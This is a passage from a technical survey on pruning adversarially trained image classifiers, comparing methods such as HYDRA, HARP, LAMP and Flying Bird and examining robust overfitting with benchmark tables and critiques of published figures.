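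The reverse happened with ResNet-18 and HYDRA at 95% sparsity, where the whole improvement came from fine-tuning. The two masks were almost equally good before fine-tuning, at 45.55% and 45.61%, but the final networks had 42.95% and 44.21%. Piras and colleagues also pruned a small vision transformer, apparently the first adversarial pruning experiment on one, and S2AP added between 1.1 and 1.4 points at sparsities of up to about 50%.

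*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) perturbs the mask itself. Its method, C-SAM, uses soft mask entries between 0 and 1 that start in proportion to the sizes of the weights, as HYDRA's scores do. C-SAM adds random noise to the mask and penalizes any disagreement between the predictions made with two noisy versions. It adds another penalty when a change to the image moves the predicted probabilities too far. If the two most likely classes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the label can change only if at least one probability moves by 0.25, half the gap between them, or more.

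In this work, a generative model produces natural changes to images, such as a different expression on a face. He and Chen report gains of up to 42% in certified robustness, but their certificate is probabilistic and applies to such changes. It gives no evidence of resistance to an attacker who can alter every pixel by 8/255.

### Whether the robust loss has to guide selection

Sehwag and colleagues argue for using the robust loss to choose which weights to remove. Their own results support this strongly at 99% sparsity but weakly at 90%, based on how much their method, HYDRA, improves PGD accuracy over the magnitude rule.

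| Dataset and network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 17.8 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-4 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 7.1 |

It makes sense that the choice matters more when fewer weights remain, but these tests also put the magnitude rule at a disadvantage because both methods removed the same share of weights from every layer. The first layer of VGG-16 has only 1,728 weights in 64 filters. At 99% sparsity it keeps 17 of them, so at least 47 filters have no weights left. A poor choice of those 17 could do a lot of harm, and a rule that kept more weights in the first layer would avoid the problem.

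The survey by Piras and colleagues found that papers with complex criteria rarely compare them with a simple one, so they ran the comparison themselves. They tested the magnitude rule with equal shares and again with LAMP, a cheap formula that sets a different sparsity for each layer. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Selection rule | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 99% | VGG-16, 90% | VGG-16, 99% |
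|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest magnitude, equal shares | 39.69% | 30.04% | 35.54% | 27.52% |
| Lowest magnitude, LAMP | 42.19% | 36.98% | 40.12% | 33.07% |
| ADMM | 43.68% | 37.21% | 39.92% | 31.30% |
| MAD | 41.10% | 29.26% | 39.80% | 25.90% |
| HYDRA | 43.34% | 38.80% | 43.81% | 35.56% |

At 99% sparsity, HYDRA led the magnitude rule with equal shares per layer by 8 to 9 points, much as in the original paper. When LAMP set the shares instead, the lead fell to 1.8 points on ResNet-18 and 2.5 on VGG-16. Most of the gain that seemed to come from the robust loss at 99% can therefore come from dividing the weights better between layers, without using adversarial images to select them. The magnitude rule with LAMP also beat MAD in all four columns and ADMM in both VGG-16 columns.

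In the benchmark, HYDRA's gains at 90% were sometimes substantial. On VGG-16, it beat the magnitude rule by 8.3 points with equal shares and by 3.7 with LAMP.

Differences of a point or two in this table are too small to rank the methods, because the methods started from different dense ResNet-18 networks, with AutoAttack accuracies of 43.50% for MAD, 44.42% for ADMM and 46.92% for HYDRA. At 90% sparsity, ADMM lost 0.7 points from these starting values and HYDRA lost 3.6. MAD may also be better than its results in the table, because Piras and colleagues fell about 5 points short when they tried to reproduce its published results.

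No experiment here compares all the rules with the same dense network, sparsity in each layer and amount of fine-tuning. Someone choosing a rule can run a small version of that comparison. The magnitude rule with LAMP needs no training beyond the adversarial fine-tuning that every method requires. Score training with the same sparsity in each layer takes perhaps 20 more epochs, and it is worth using if it improves the fine-tuned network's accuracy under AutoAttack by more than the spread between runs.

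## How much to remove from each layer, and whether to remove weights or filters

A network pruned to 99% sparsity keeps 1% of its weights, which can be divided among its layers in different ways. Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights and another has 99,000. Uniform sparsity removes the same share from both, which leaves 10 weights in the small layer and 990 in the large one. Global sparsity ranks all 100,000 weights in one list and keeps the top 1,000, whichever layer they are in. Learned sparsity gives each layer its own share and adjusts the shares during training.

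HYDRA and the ADMM method prune every layer to the same sparsity, as does He and Chen's more recent C-SAM. Uniform sparsity is simple, but it can leave small layers with too few weights to function. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) report an extreme case in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, where they tested BCS-P, a method that samples connections while it trains a sparse network. BCS-P can keep a different proportion of weights in each layer, but at 99.9% sparsity the proportions came out almost equal. VGG-16 kept only two of the 1,728 weights in its first layer, and its accuracy was 10%, the chance level. When they started BCS-P from the layer proportions that LAMP computes, the network reached 43.77% clean accuracy and 30.34% under PGD.

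### The LAMP score

Ranking all weights by size can do even more damage, because a layer whose weights are all small may lose every one of them. LAMP, from *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020), also ranks all the weights in one list, but it rescales them first. With the weights of a layer sorted from smallest to largest, the score of weight $u$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \frac{W_u^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} W_v^2}$$

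The sum covers the weight itself and every larger one in the same layer. If three weights have squares of 1, 4 and 9, their scores are 1/14, 4/13 and 9/9, or about 0.07, 0.31 and 1. The largest weight in any layer always scores 1, the maximum, so a cutoff below 1 cannot empty a layer.

Suppose the network also has a second layer whose squared weights are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and pruning keeps two of the six weights. Ranking by size keeps the two largest weights of the first layer and removes the whole second layer. LAMP gives the two layers identical scores, because a constant factor cancels out of the fraction, so each layer keeps its largest weight.

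LAMP also keeps a larger share of the weights in small layers. In a layer of equal weights, the scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a cutoff of 0.15 keeps six weights whether the layer started with ten or a hundred. Real weights are not equal, but LAMP still tends to leave similar numbers of weights in layers of very different sizes. It needs no training images and has no settings to tune. The guarantee that each layer keeps at least one weight offers little protection, though, because a layer with only one weight passes on almost no information.

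### How HARP learns the shares

HARP, the method that Zhao and Wressnegger propose, uses trainable scores for the weights, as HYDRA does, and adds one trainable number for each layer. It has four steps:

1. Start from an adversarially trained network, hold its weights fixed, and give each weight a score in proportion to its value.
2. Give every layer the same initial share of weights to keep, for example 10% when the final target is 1%.
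3. For 20 epochs, attack the pruned network with PGD and update the scores and the layer shares together, while gradually raising the penalty for excess size.
4. Fix the mask and fine-tune the remaining weights adversarially for 100 epochs.

The trainable number $r_l$ can take any value, and a sigmoid function turns it into the share $a_l$ that layer $l$ keeps:

$$a_l = a_{\min} + (1 - a_{\min})\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_l)$$

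The floor $a_{\min}$ is a tenth of the overall target for the fraction of weights kept. At 99% sparsity, it is 0.1% of the layer, or fewer than two weights in the first layer of VGG-16. The adversarial loss therefore does much more than the floor to protect a small layer.

The size target enters as a second term in the loss. If the network has $N$ weights, currently keeps $K$ of them and should keep a share $a_t$, HARP minimizes

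$$L_{\text{robust}} + \gamma\,\max\Big(\frac{K}{a_t N} - 1,\; 0\Big)$$

The second term is zero once the network is small enough, so shrinking it further does not lower the penalty. Until then, the penalty affects large layers most, because a given change in their share changes $K$ the most.

The gradient of the adversarial loss reaches $r_l$ through the straight-through estimator and is proportional to $\sum_i \theta_i\,\partial L/\partial w_i$ over the layer's weights. A negative sum suggests that keeping more of the layer's weights would reduce the loss, so gradient descent increases the share kept.

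If a network starts with 10% of its weights and the target is 1%, it has ten times as many weights as the target allows, so the size term is 9. With $\gamma = 0.01$, this term adds only 0.09 to the loss, so training mainly improves robustness. HARP then raises $\gamma$ in steps of 0.01. In Zhao and Wressnegger's example, VGG-16 reached its target at $\gamma = 0.11$, and after that training lowered the adversarial loss within the size limit. When they pruned VGG-16 to 99.9% sparsity, steps of 0.001 were too small for it to reach the target, and steps of 1.0 limited how much its accuracy could improve.

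### Shares or scores?

Zhao and Wressnegger also trained the shares and the scores separately. These are the accuracies under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, for networks that started from PGD adversarial training:

| Network and sparsity | Learned shares only | Learned scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 99% | 46.64% | 43.69% | 50.36% |
| VGG-16, 99% | 46.74% | 39.80% | 48.71% |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% | 27.54% | 35.92% | 39.39% |
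| VGG-16, 99.9% | 28.02% | 34.03% | 37.36% |

At 99%, choosing how much to remove from each layer did more good than choosing which weights to remove. At 99.9% the order reversed. (For ResNet-18 with two other kinds of adversarial training, the published 99.9% figures are identical to the 99% ones, which must be a copying error.)

LAMP sets the shares with a formula instead of learning them. With LAMP's shares, HYDRA's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity rose from 45.84% to 50.07% on ResNet-18 and from 41.47% to 47.96% on VGG-16. Both results are within a point of HARP's, so the formula closes nearly all of the gap between HYDRA and HARP at this sparsity.

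On ImageNet, however, LAMP's shares lowered HYDRA's AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-50 from 19.76% to 16.95% at 90% sparsity and from 10.01% to 7.78% at 99%. HARP reached 22.57% and 11.24% at the same sparsities. It kept more weights in the early layers and in the last layer, which connects to a thousand classes. LAMP is a good first choice on a small dataset, but on a large one it needs to be compared with uniform shares.

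### The benchmark and HARP's flat curve

The 2024 benchmark by Piras and colleagues tests all these methods with AutoAttack at 8/255. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it has these robust accuracies:

| Method | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40% | 45.50% | +0.10 |
| Flying Bird | 46.49% | 42.02% | −4.47 |
| HYDRA | 43.34% | 38.80% | −4.54 |
| Lowest magnitude, LAMP shares | 42.19% | 36.98% | −5.21 |
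| Lowest magnitude, uniform shares | 39.69% | 30.04% | −9.65 |

HARP is well ahead at 99% sparsity, but its results are odd. Going from 90% to 99% sparsity removes nine-tenths of the remaining weights, and every other method loses robust accuracy as a result. The benchmark lists HARP's dense starting network at 49.48%. By these figures, removing the first 90% of the weights lowered HARP's robust accuracy by about four points, and removing the next 9% lowered it no further.

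HARP's own paper points to an explanation. Zhao and Wressnegger pruned one ResNet-18 that they had trained on PGD examples in the usual way and another that they had trained with TRADES, which penalizes differences between the network's predictions on original and attacked images. Clean accuracy comes before the slash and AutoAttack accuracy after it:

| Adversarial training | Dense | HARP, 99% sparsity |
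|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.89 / 45.30 | 80.13 / 45.58 |
| TRADES | 81.30 / 49.48 | 77.90 / 45.53 |

The benchmark gives the dense accuracy of the TRADES network, but its HARP networks have a clean accuracy of about 83%, which is higher than the dense TRADES network's and very close to the dense PGD network's. The benchmark may therefore have compared networks pruned from the PGD network with the dense TRADES network. Or the HARP networks may have started from TRADES and moved toward the PGD figures during fine-tuning, since HARP's pseudocode uses the ordinary adversarial loss at that stage. Neither paper has enough detail to tell which happened.

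Under either explanation, about 45% seems to be the level this kind of training reaches on ResNet-18 at any size down to 1% of the weights, so the stable result probably doesn't show that pruning is harmless. A TRADES network loses about four points when 99% of its weights are removed. The 2024 table therefore probably makes HARP's curve look flatter than it is and overstates its loss at 90%.

A later rerun supports this. In the 2025 paper on S2AP, the method that perturbs pruning scores, Piras and colleagues used TRADES for pretraining, pruning and fine-tuning alike. HARP on ResNet-18 then had 48.86% robust accuracy at 80% sparsity, 49.47% at 90%, 48.29% at 95% and 42.24% at 99%. The curve is flat as far as 95% and then drops by six points. The same paper has the fairest comparison of learned and uniform shares, because HARP and HYDRA had the same training budget and the same kind of starting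 network:

| Network | HARP, 90% | HYDRA, 90% | HARP, 99% | HYDRA, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.47% | 46.76% | 42.24% | 36.10% |
| VGG-16 | 45.53% | 43.07% | 41.38% | 33.24% |
| WRN-28-4 | 50.52% | 50.17% | 44.68% | 42.28% |

HARP's lead is largest on VGG-16 at 99% pruning, at 8 points, and negligible on the wide network at 90%. The two methods differ mainly in how much they remove from each layer, so the lead roughly measures the benefit of choosing those amounts better.

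Adding S2AP to HARP gave a robust accuracy of 50.34% on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity and 42.98% at 99%. The result at 90% sparsity is higher than any in the 2024 benchmark for that network, though starting from a stronger TRADES model accounts for at least part of the difference. The result at 99% sparsity is lower than the benchmark's 45.50% for HARP alone, at a clean accuracy of 81.46%.

HARP sometimes does worse than HYDRA. When Zhao and Wressnegger pruned a TRADES ResNet-18 to 99% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, HARP had 57.80% accuracy under PGD and HYDRA had 49.10%. Under AutoAttack, HYDRA was ahead, with 40.68% against HARP's 36.42%. The gap between the two attacks was 15 points for the dense network, 21 for HARP and 8 for HYDRA. A gap that grows with pruning is a warning sign of gradient masking. In the S2AP paper's rerun, HYDRA was also ahead on this network at 99%,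 with 40.83% against 35.24%, so the reversal is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

On ImageNet, robust accuracy falls sharply as sparsity increases. In the rerun, HARP's robust accuracy on ResNet-50 fell from 33.01% at 80% sparsity to 24.05% at 90% and 12.92% at 99%. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and small images, so a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights has many more than it needs.

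### Removing filters

In filter pruning, "90% sparsity" can mean removing 90% of the weights or 90% of the filters. These give different networks, because removing a filter also removes the matching input channel of the next layer. For example, a layer with 64 input channels, 64 filters and 3-by-3 kernels has 36,864 weights. If every layer keeps 20 of its 64 filters, this one keeps 20 × 20 × 9 = 3,600 weights, about 10%. If every layer keeps only 6 filters, removing roughly 90% of them, this one keeps 324 weights, less than 1%.

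The filter version of HARP avoids this by counting operations. It replaces the number of weights in the size term with the number of operations per image:

$$\max\Big(\frac{\mathrm{FLOPs}(\text{pruned})}{a_t\,\mathrm{FLOPs}(\text{dense})} - 1,\; 0\Big)$$

Each channel has one score, which starts in proportion to the sum of its absolute weights. Residual networks need an extra rule because a shortcut adds the output of one layer to that of a later one, and the two must have the same number of channels. HARP therefore prunes the same share of channels from the shortcut layer as from the layer it has to match. Under PGD attack on CIFAR-10, ADMM was about as accurate as HARP until the networks had a quarter of their original operations, but was less accurate at a tenth and a twentieth. HYDRA's accuracy already dropped a lot when it halved the operations.

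The benchmark lets one compare filters with weights. For ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, the AutoAttack accuracies are:

| Method | Single weights removed | Filters removed |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40% | 41.59% |
| TwinRep | 42.93% | 44.30% |

HARP did nearly four points worse when removing filters than when removing single weights. This is expected, because removing whole filters leaves fewer ways to choose what stays. TwinRep did slightly better with filters, but this can't be a real advantage of filters at an equal number of weights. Any mask that removes whole filters is also a mask on single weights, so the best possible weight mask is at least as good. More likely, TwinRep's search for single weights finds a mask much worse than the best one, or the two networks differ in their training or in what "90%" means.

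TwinRep trains each weight $w$ as a product of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and multiplies them together afterwards, so the final network is no larger. The product changes how training behaves. One gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the weight by roughly

$$\Delta w \approx -\eta\,(u^2 + v^2)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

A weight whose two factors are both near zero barely changes during training, while one with large factors changes quickly. This tends to separate the weights that matter from those that are easy to remove. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared values, strengthens this effect when applied to the factors. Because $(u^2+v^2)/2$ is never less than $|w| = |uv|$, the penalty acts like one on the absolute size of the weight, which is a standard way to drive weights to zero.

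Adversarial Neural Pruning, an older filter method that suppresses features distorted by attacks, reported 56.21% accuracy under PGD for VGG-16, far above its rivals. Zhao and Wressnegger found that this figure was inflated because the code weakened the attack. It rescaled the images so that many pixel values fell outside the range from 0 to 1, then clipped the attacked images to that range. They got 57.33% PGD accuracy with the original code, but 31.10% when pixel values ran from 0 to 1, with clean accuracy of 76.30%.

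### What the hardware can skip

HARP loses four points by removing filters, but this makes the network faster on any processor. Removing individual weights seldom does, because ordinary processors multiply numbers in blocks. A processor that handles 16 weights at a time can skip a block only when all 16 are zero. If the zeros are scattered at random, it can skip 19% of the blocks at 90% sparsity and 85% at 99%.

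Instead of keeping the removed weights as zeros, we can store only the remaining weights and their positions. The processor then has to fetch inputs from irregular places in memory, which can take longer than multiplying by zero. The 2024 benchmark includes no timings. Its rankings are based on accuracy at a given number of weights, so they give little indication of which network would run fastest.

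Semi-structured patterns are a compromise between removing individual weights and removing whole filters. The best known is 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four neighbouring weights are nonzero. Nvidia's graphics processors have supported it since 2020. The chip stores two values and a two-bit position for each, which at 16-bit precision takes 36 bits per group instead of 64, and it can perform up to twice as many multiplications per second. Actual gains are smaller when memory or other layers are the bottleneck. The pattern keeps exactly half the weights in every layer, so sparsity cannot exceed 50% or vary between layers. HYDRA-style scores could still determine which two weights to keep in each group. A 2:4 mask might barely reduce robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, since networks there lose little at 80% sparsity when any weights can be removed, but this needs testing under AutoAttack.

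On a chip that skips individual zero weights, the share of weights kept in each layer affects speed as well as accuracy. HARP tends to keep more weights in the first layers, where each weight requires the most operations, so its networks can be slower than uniformly pruned ones of the same size. Setting the pruning target in operations, as HARP does for filters, partly addresses this. *Layer-adaptive Structured Pruning Guided by Latency* (2023) extends the LAMP score to whole structures and uses latency to guide which ones to remove.

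## Training a sparse network from the start to limit robust overfitting

HYDRA and HARP start with a dense network that has already completed adversarial training. Training a sparse network, in which most weights are zero, from the first epoch avoids that stage and saves computation if the hardware can skip zeros. It may also reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training while robust accuracy on training images is still rising.

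### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually holds up however long training lasts. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training is different. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, accuracy under ten-step PGD reached 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on adversarial training images kept falling. The same thing happened on other datasets:

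| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Late fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The simple remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that is most robust on images held out from training. Using 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, Rice and colleagues picked a ResNet-18 checkpoint with 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run.

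Early stopping may also explain some published gains over PGD training. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES on CIFAR-10, which had seemed a clear advance, came from an early checkpoint. PGD training reached 57.7% under the same attack when it was also stopped early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Comparing a network stopped early with one trained to the end can therefore measure the effect of stopping more than the difference between methods.

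They tried several other remedies, and none did better on its own. The one closest to pruning was an L1 penalty on the weights. It reduced the late drop in robust accuracy to 4.4 points, but its best checkpoint reached 51.4%, about two points below the best checkpoint without the penalty. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

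### Robust Bird

*Sparsity Winning Twice*, published in 2022, tests sparsity itself as a remedy. Its simplest method, Robust Bird, relies on the observation that the set of largest weights settles early in training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a dense network on ordinary images for one epoch.
2. Compute the mask that would remove the smallest weights at the target sparsity, without applying it.
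3. Count how many entries differ from the previous epoch's mask (the Hamming distance).
4. Repeat until the last few distances are all below a threshold of 0.1.
5. Apply the mask, return the remaining weights to their random starting values, and train adversarially for 200 epochs.

If the distance is the share of all mask entries that differ, this threshold is too loose at high sparsity. Two unrelated random masks that each keep 5% of the weights differ in about 9.5% of their entries, so they would pass at 95% sparsity. At 90%, two masks can pass even if they differ in nearly half of the weights they keep. When reimplementing the method, it would be better to measure the change relative to the number of weights kept.

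The published operation counts imply that the mask search takes about 50 epochs of ordinary training, roughly 2% of the compute needed to train the dense network adversarially. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, masks from ordinary training gave slightly higher robust accuracy than masks from adversarial training (25.83% against 25.34%). That difference is too small to show that ordinary training finds better masks, but using it for the search doesn't seem to reduce robust accuracy.

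Robust Bird's search for a mask may not be worth doing. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, a random mask with a suitable share of weights in each layer, which requires no search, was slightly more robust than Robust Bird's mask at the best checkpoint. At the end of training, the random mask's robust accuracy was 48.05%, compared with 46.56% for Robust Bird's.

### Flying Bird and Flying Bird+

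Flying Bird starts with a random mask and changes it during adversarial training. Every 2,000 weight updates, or about 35 times in a run, it removes a share $k$ of the remaining weights, choosing those with the smallest magnitudes. It then restores the same number of removed weights, choosing those with the largest gradients. The share starts at $k_0 = 50\%$ and shrinks along a cosine curve, usually written as

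$$k_t = \frac{k_0}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

where $T$ is the length of training. Halfway through, $k$ is 25%, and near the end the mask hardly changes.

The gradient of a removed weight predicts how quickly the loss would fall if the weight could move. Suppose a layer keeps the weights 0.9, −0.4 and 0.05, and the three removed weights have gradients of 0.1, −2 and 0.3. If Flying Bird exchanges one weight, it drops the 0.05 and restores the weight whose gradient is −2. The restored weight starts at zero, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the next update moves it to 0.2.

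Flying Bird+ also lets the number of weights change. After every epoch, it records the gap in robust accuracy between training and held-out images, and the loss on attacked held-out images. If the gap widened in most of the last five epochs, a sign of overfitting, it removes more weights than usual. If the held-out loss has mostly stopped changing, which *Sparsity Winning Twice* treats as a sign of underfitting, it restores more weights than usual.

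The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. It restores more weights when the held-out loss keeps rising, which is normally a sign of overfitting. It also increases the share of weights removed by only 0.4% of its current value, which could shrink the network by less than 7% over 35 changes of mask. Yet at 90% starting sparsity, Flying Bird+ ended up needing less than half the operations of Flying Bird. The actual code presumably works differently, so it is safer to rely on than the pseudocode.

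### Sampling the connections

Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021), in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*, proposed BCS-P, the method that failed at 99.9% sparsity in Zhao and Wressnegger's test. BCS-P restores connections at random. It builds on *Deep Rewiring* (2017), which treats both the weights and the pattern of connections as random quantities. Training then draws networks from a probability distribution that favours a good fit to the data and small weights.

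Each connection has a fixed sign $s_i$ and a trainable number $\theta_i$ that sets its magnitude:

$$w_i = s_i\,\max(\theta_i,\,0), \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\Big(L_{\text{robust}} - \log p(\theta)\Big) + \text{noise}$$

Here $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the adversarial loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ is the prior, which pulls magnitudes toward zero. The noise keeps the updates moving through the distribution instead of settling at one minimum. When $\theta_i$ drops below zero, the connection disappears and a randomly chosen one replaces it. For example, a negative connection with $\theta_i = 0.02$ has a weight of −0.02. If an update lowers $\theta_i$ by 0.03, the connection disappears, whereas an ordinary weight would have become positive.

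Random replacement brings back many useless connections, which later updates have to remove, but it saves memory. Flying Bird needs the gradients of all the removed weights whenever it changes the mask, so it briefly has to handle as many numbers as dense training does. Connectivity sampling avoids this because it chooses replacements at random, so it could run on a chip with room only for the sparse network.

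Özdenizci and Legenstein compared their method with two kinds of fixed mask on CIFAR-10. One was random, and the other had the same number of connections in each layer as their finished network. Their method beat both, so moving the connections had a benefit beyond setting how many each layer has. They also reported higher robust accuracy than HYDRA and ADMM. Their goal was robustness at a given size, not less overfitting. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) had the same goal in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, which studies networks whose units communicate in pulses.

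### How much of the gap sparsity closes

*Sparsity Winning Twice* reported test accuracy both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. These are the results of Flying Bird+ for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

| Sparsity at the start | Best checkpoint | End of training | Late fall | Training robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 51.10% | 43.61% | 7.49 | 82.43% |
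| 40% | 51.25% | 43.45% | 7.80 | 77.83% |
| 80% | 51.70% | 47.51% | 4.19 | 71.40% |
| 90% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 1.61 | 64.43% |
| 95% | 49.37% | 48.84% | 0.53 | 58.11% |

The last column is the final test accuracy plus the published gap between training and test robust accuracy. This assumes that the gap refers to the final checkpoint. That is very likely, because otherwise the dense network would have had almost 90% training robust accuracy before it began to overfit.

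At 90% sparsity, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 38.82 to 15.16 points, which *Sparsity Winning Twice* presents as a large improvement in generalization. Of that 23.7-point reduction, 18.0 points came from lower training accuracy, which is not useful by itself, and 5.7 came from higher test accuracy. The imbalance was greater on CIFAR-100 at 80% sparsity, where training accuracy fell by 30.7 points and test accuracy rose by 3.8.

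The 5.7-point advantage is over a dense network trained to the end, which is unnecessary because training can be stopped early. Flying Bird+ was 0.2 points worse than the early-stopped dense network at 90% sparsity. Its 0.6-point lead at 80% disappeared under AutoAttack and may be within the spread between runs. In a separate test of how often to change the mask, a run with apparently the same settings had 51.19% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 48.39% at the end. These figures match neither the 80% sparsity results nor the 90% results.

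Sparsity reduces the damage from stopping at the wrong time, but it isn't a better remedy than early stopping. At 80% sparsity it doesn't replace early stopping either, since the network still loses 4.19 points if training continues. The damage is also smaller under AutoAttack, where the dense network fell from 47.41% to 41.59% and Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity fell from 47.06% to 44.09%. For someone who needs a compact network, the more valuable result is that a network with at most a tenth of the weights nearly matches the early-stopped dense one under PGD.

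Clean accuracy tends to keep rising after robust accuracy has peaked, and a sparse network can make this gain while losing less robust accuracy, a benefit the gap doesn't capture. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity gained 2.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.6 points of robust accuracy, which some users would accept. The dense network gained 2.2 points and lost 7.5.

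### Where the late fall did not shrink

The effect depends heavily on the network. This table shows how many points PGD accuracy falls late in training for the dense network and for two methods at 80% sparsity. WRN-34-10 is a very wide residual network, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Dense | Robust Bird | Flying Bird+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 7.49 | 4.08 | 4.19 |
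| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 7.31 | 4.72 | 3.29 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 5.08 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5.60 | 6.03 | 3.01 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 4.70 | 5.98 | 3.90 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 7.90 | – | 8.52 |

On VGG-16, Robust Bird slightly worsened the fall in robust accuracy late in training at 80% sparsity. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the fall only at 90% sparsity, to 2.96 points. *Sparsity Winning Twice* counts the 80% result as a success because the gap between training and test robust accuracy narrowed from 28.00 to 23.57 points. But the gap narrowed only because the sparse network's training accuracy was 5.5 points lower than the dense network's, and its test accuracy at the end of training was also 1.1 points lower.

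Other sparse methods showed the same pattern as Robust Bird. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, all nine sparse methods at 80% sparsity had a smaller gap than the dense network, but for eight of them test accuracy fell more late in training. The gap is therefore a poor measure of robust overfitting, and the best and final test accuracies are a better basis for comparing methods.

The wide network may have had too many weights left. WRN-34-10 has about 46 million, so at 80% sparsity it keeps about 9 million, not far below the 11 million in a dense ResNet-18. The sparse WRN-34-10 still had about 94% robust accuracy on the training set at the end of training.

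Shrinking a network in other ways can also reduce the late drop in robust accuracy. A small dense ResNet with a tenth of the weights lost only 1.33 points by the end of training, less than Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting at every width they tried, but the best checkpoint kept improving as networks got wider, so a network small enough to avoid robust overfitting altogether may well be less robust.

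In principle, high-capacity networks can overfit without harm. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that some large networks can fit their adversarial training examples almost perfectly and still classify new ones well, under conditions that include well-separated classes. They also concluded that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable. Their proof constructs such networks directly, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find one.

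### The flat-loss explanation

*Sparsity Winning Twice* explains its results by the flatness of the loss around a minimum. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Training and test images give slightly different loss surfaces, so the weights that minimize one don't quite minimize the other. If the two minima are a distance $d$ apart along a direction with curvature $h$, the extra test loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$. With $d = 0.1$, a curvature of 100 adds 0.5 to the test loss, while a curvature of 4 adds 0.02.

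The evidence is a set of plots in which Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity reaches a wider minimum of the loss than the dense network. Other plots show that Robust Bird's networks have a flatter loss before adversarial training begins, but only at 30% sparsity, far below the levels at which robust overfitting shrank.

Plots like these are hard to interpret because flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output of a simple ReLU network unchanged but makes the loss look flatter in some directions and steeper in others. The sparse networks also fit the training images less closely, so the plots can't separate the effect of flatness from that of reduced capacity.

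Lower capacity seems the simpler explanation for the smaller drop in robust accuracy late in training, since the small dense network also had a smaller drop. Flatness may have more to do with why networks of similar size differ at their best checkpoints. At 90% sparsity, the best and worst networks were about four points apart at those checkpoints.

### Weight averaging and distillation

Stochastic weight averaging and distillation also smooth training and reduce robust overfitting. Stochastic weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights from many points late in training, which tends to lie nearer the middle of a valley in the loss than any single checkpoint. Distillation's softened targets discourage the network from becoming completely confident about every training image. *Sparsity Winning Twice* reports that adding Flying Bird+ to these techniques further raised the robust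 accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so sparsity seems to add a separate benefit.

Averaging checkpoints while the mask is still changing can make the network less sparse. If two checkpoints keep 100 weights each and have 90 of them in common, their average has 110 nonzero weights. An engineer can avoid this by freezing the mask before averaging begins, or can prune the average back to the target size and test it again.

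### Later tests

In their 2024 benchmark, Piras and colleagues retested Robust Bird and Flying Bird with AutoAttack, but they give only one accuracy for each network, so their results don't measure the fall in robust accuracy late in training. (They couldn't get the connectivity-sampling code to work with their networks.) An indirect sign of overfitting is that robust accuracy rose when sparsity went from 90% to 95% in six of the eight combinations of method, network and dataset.

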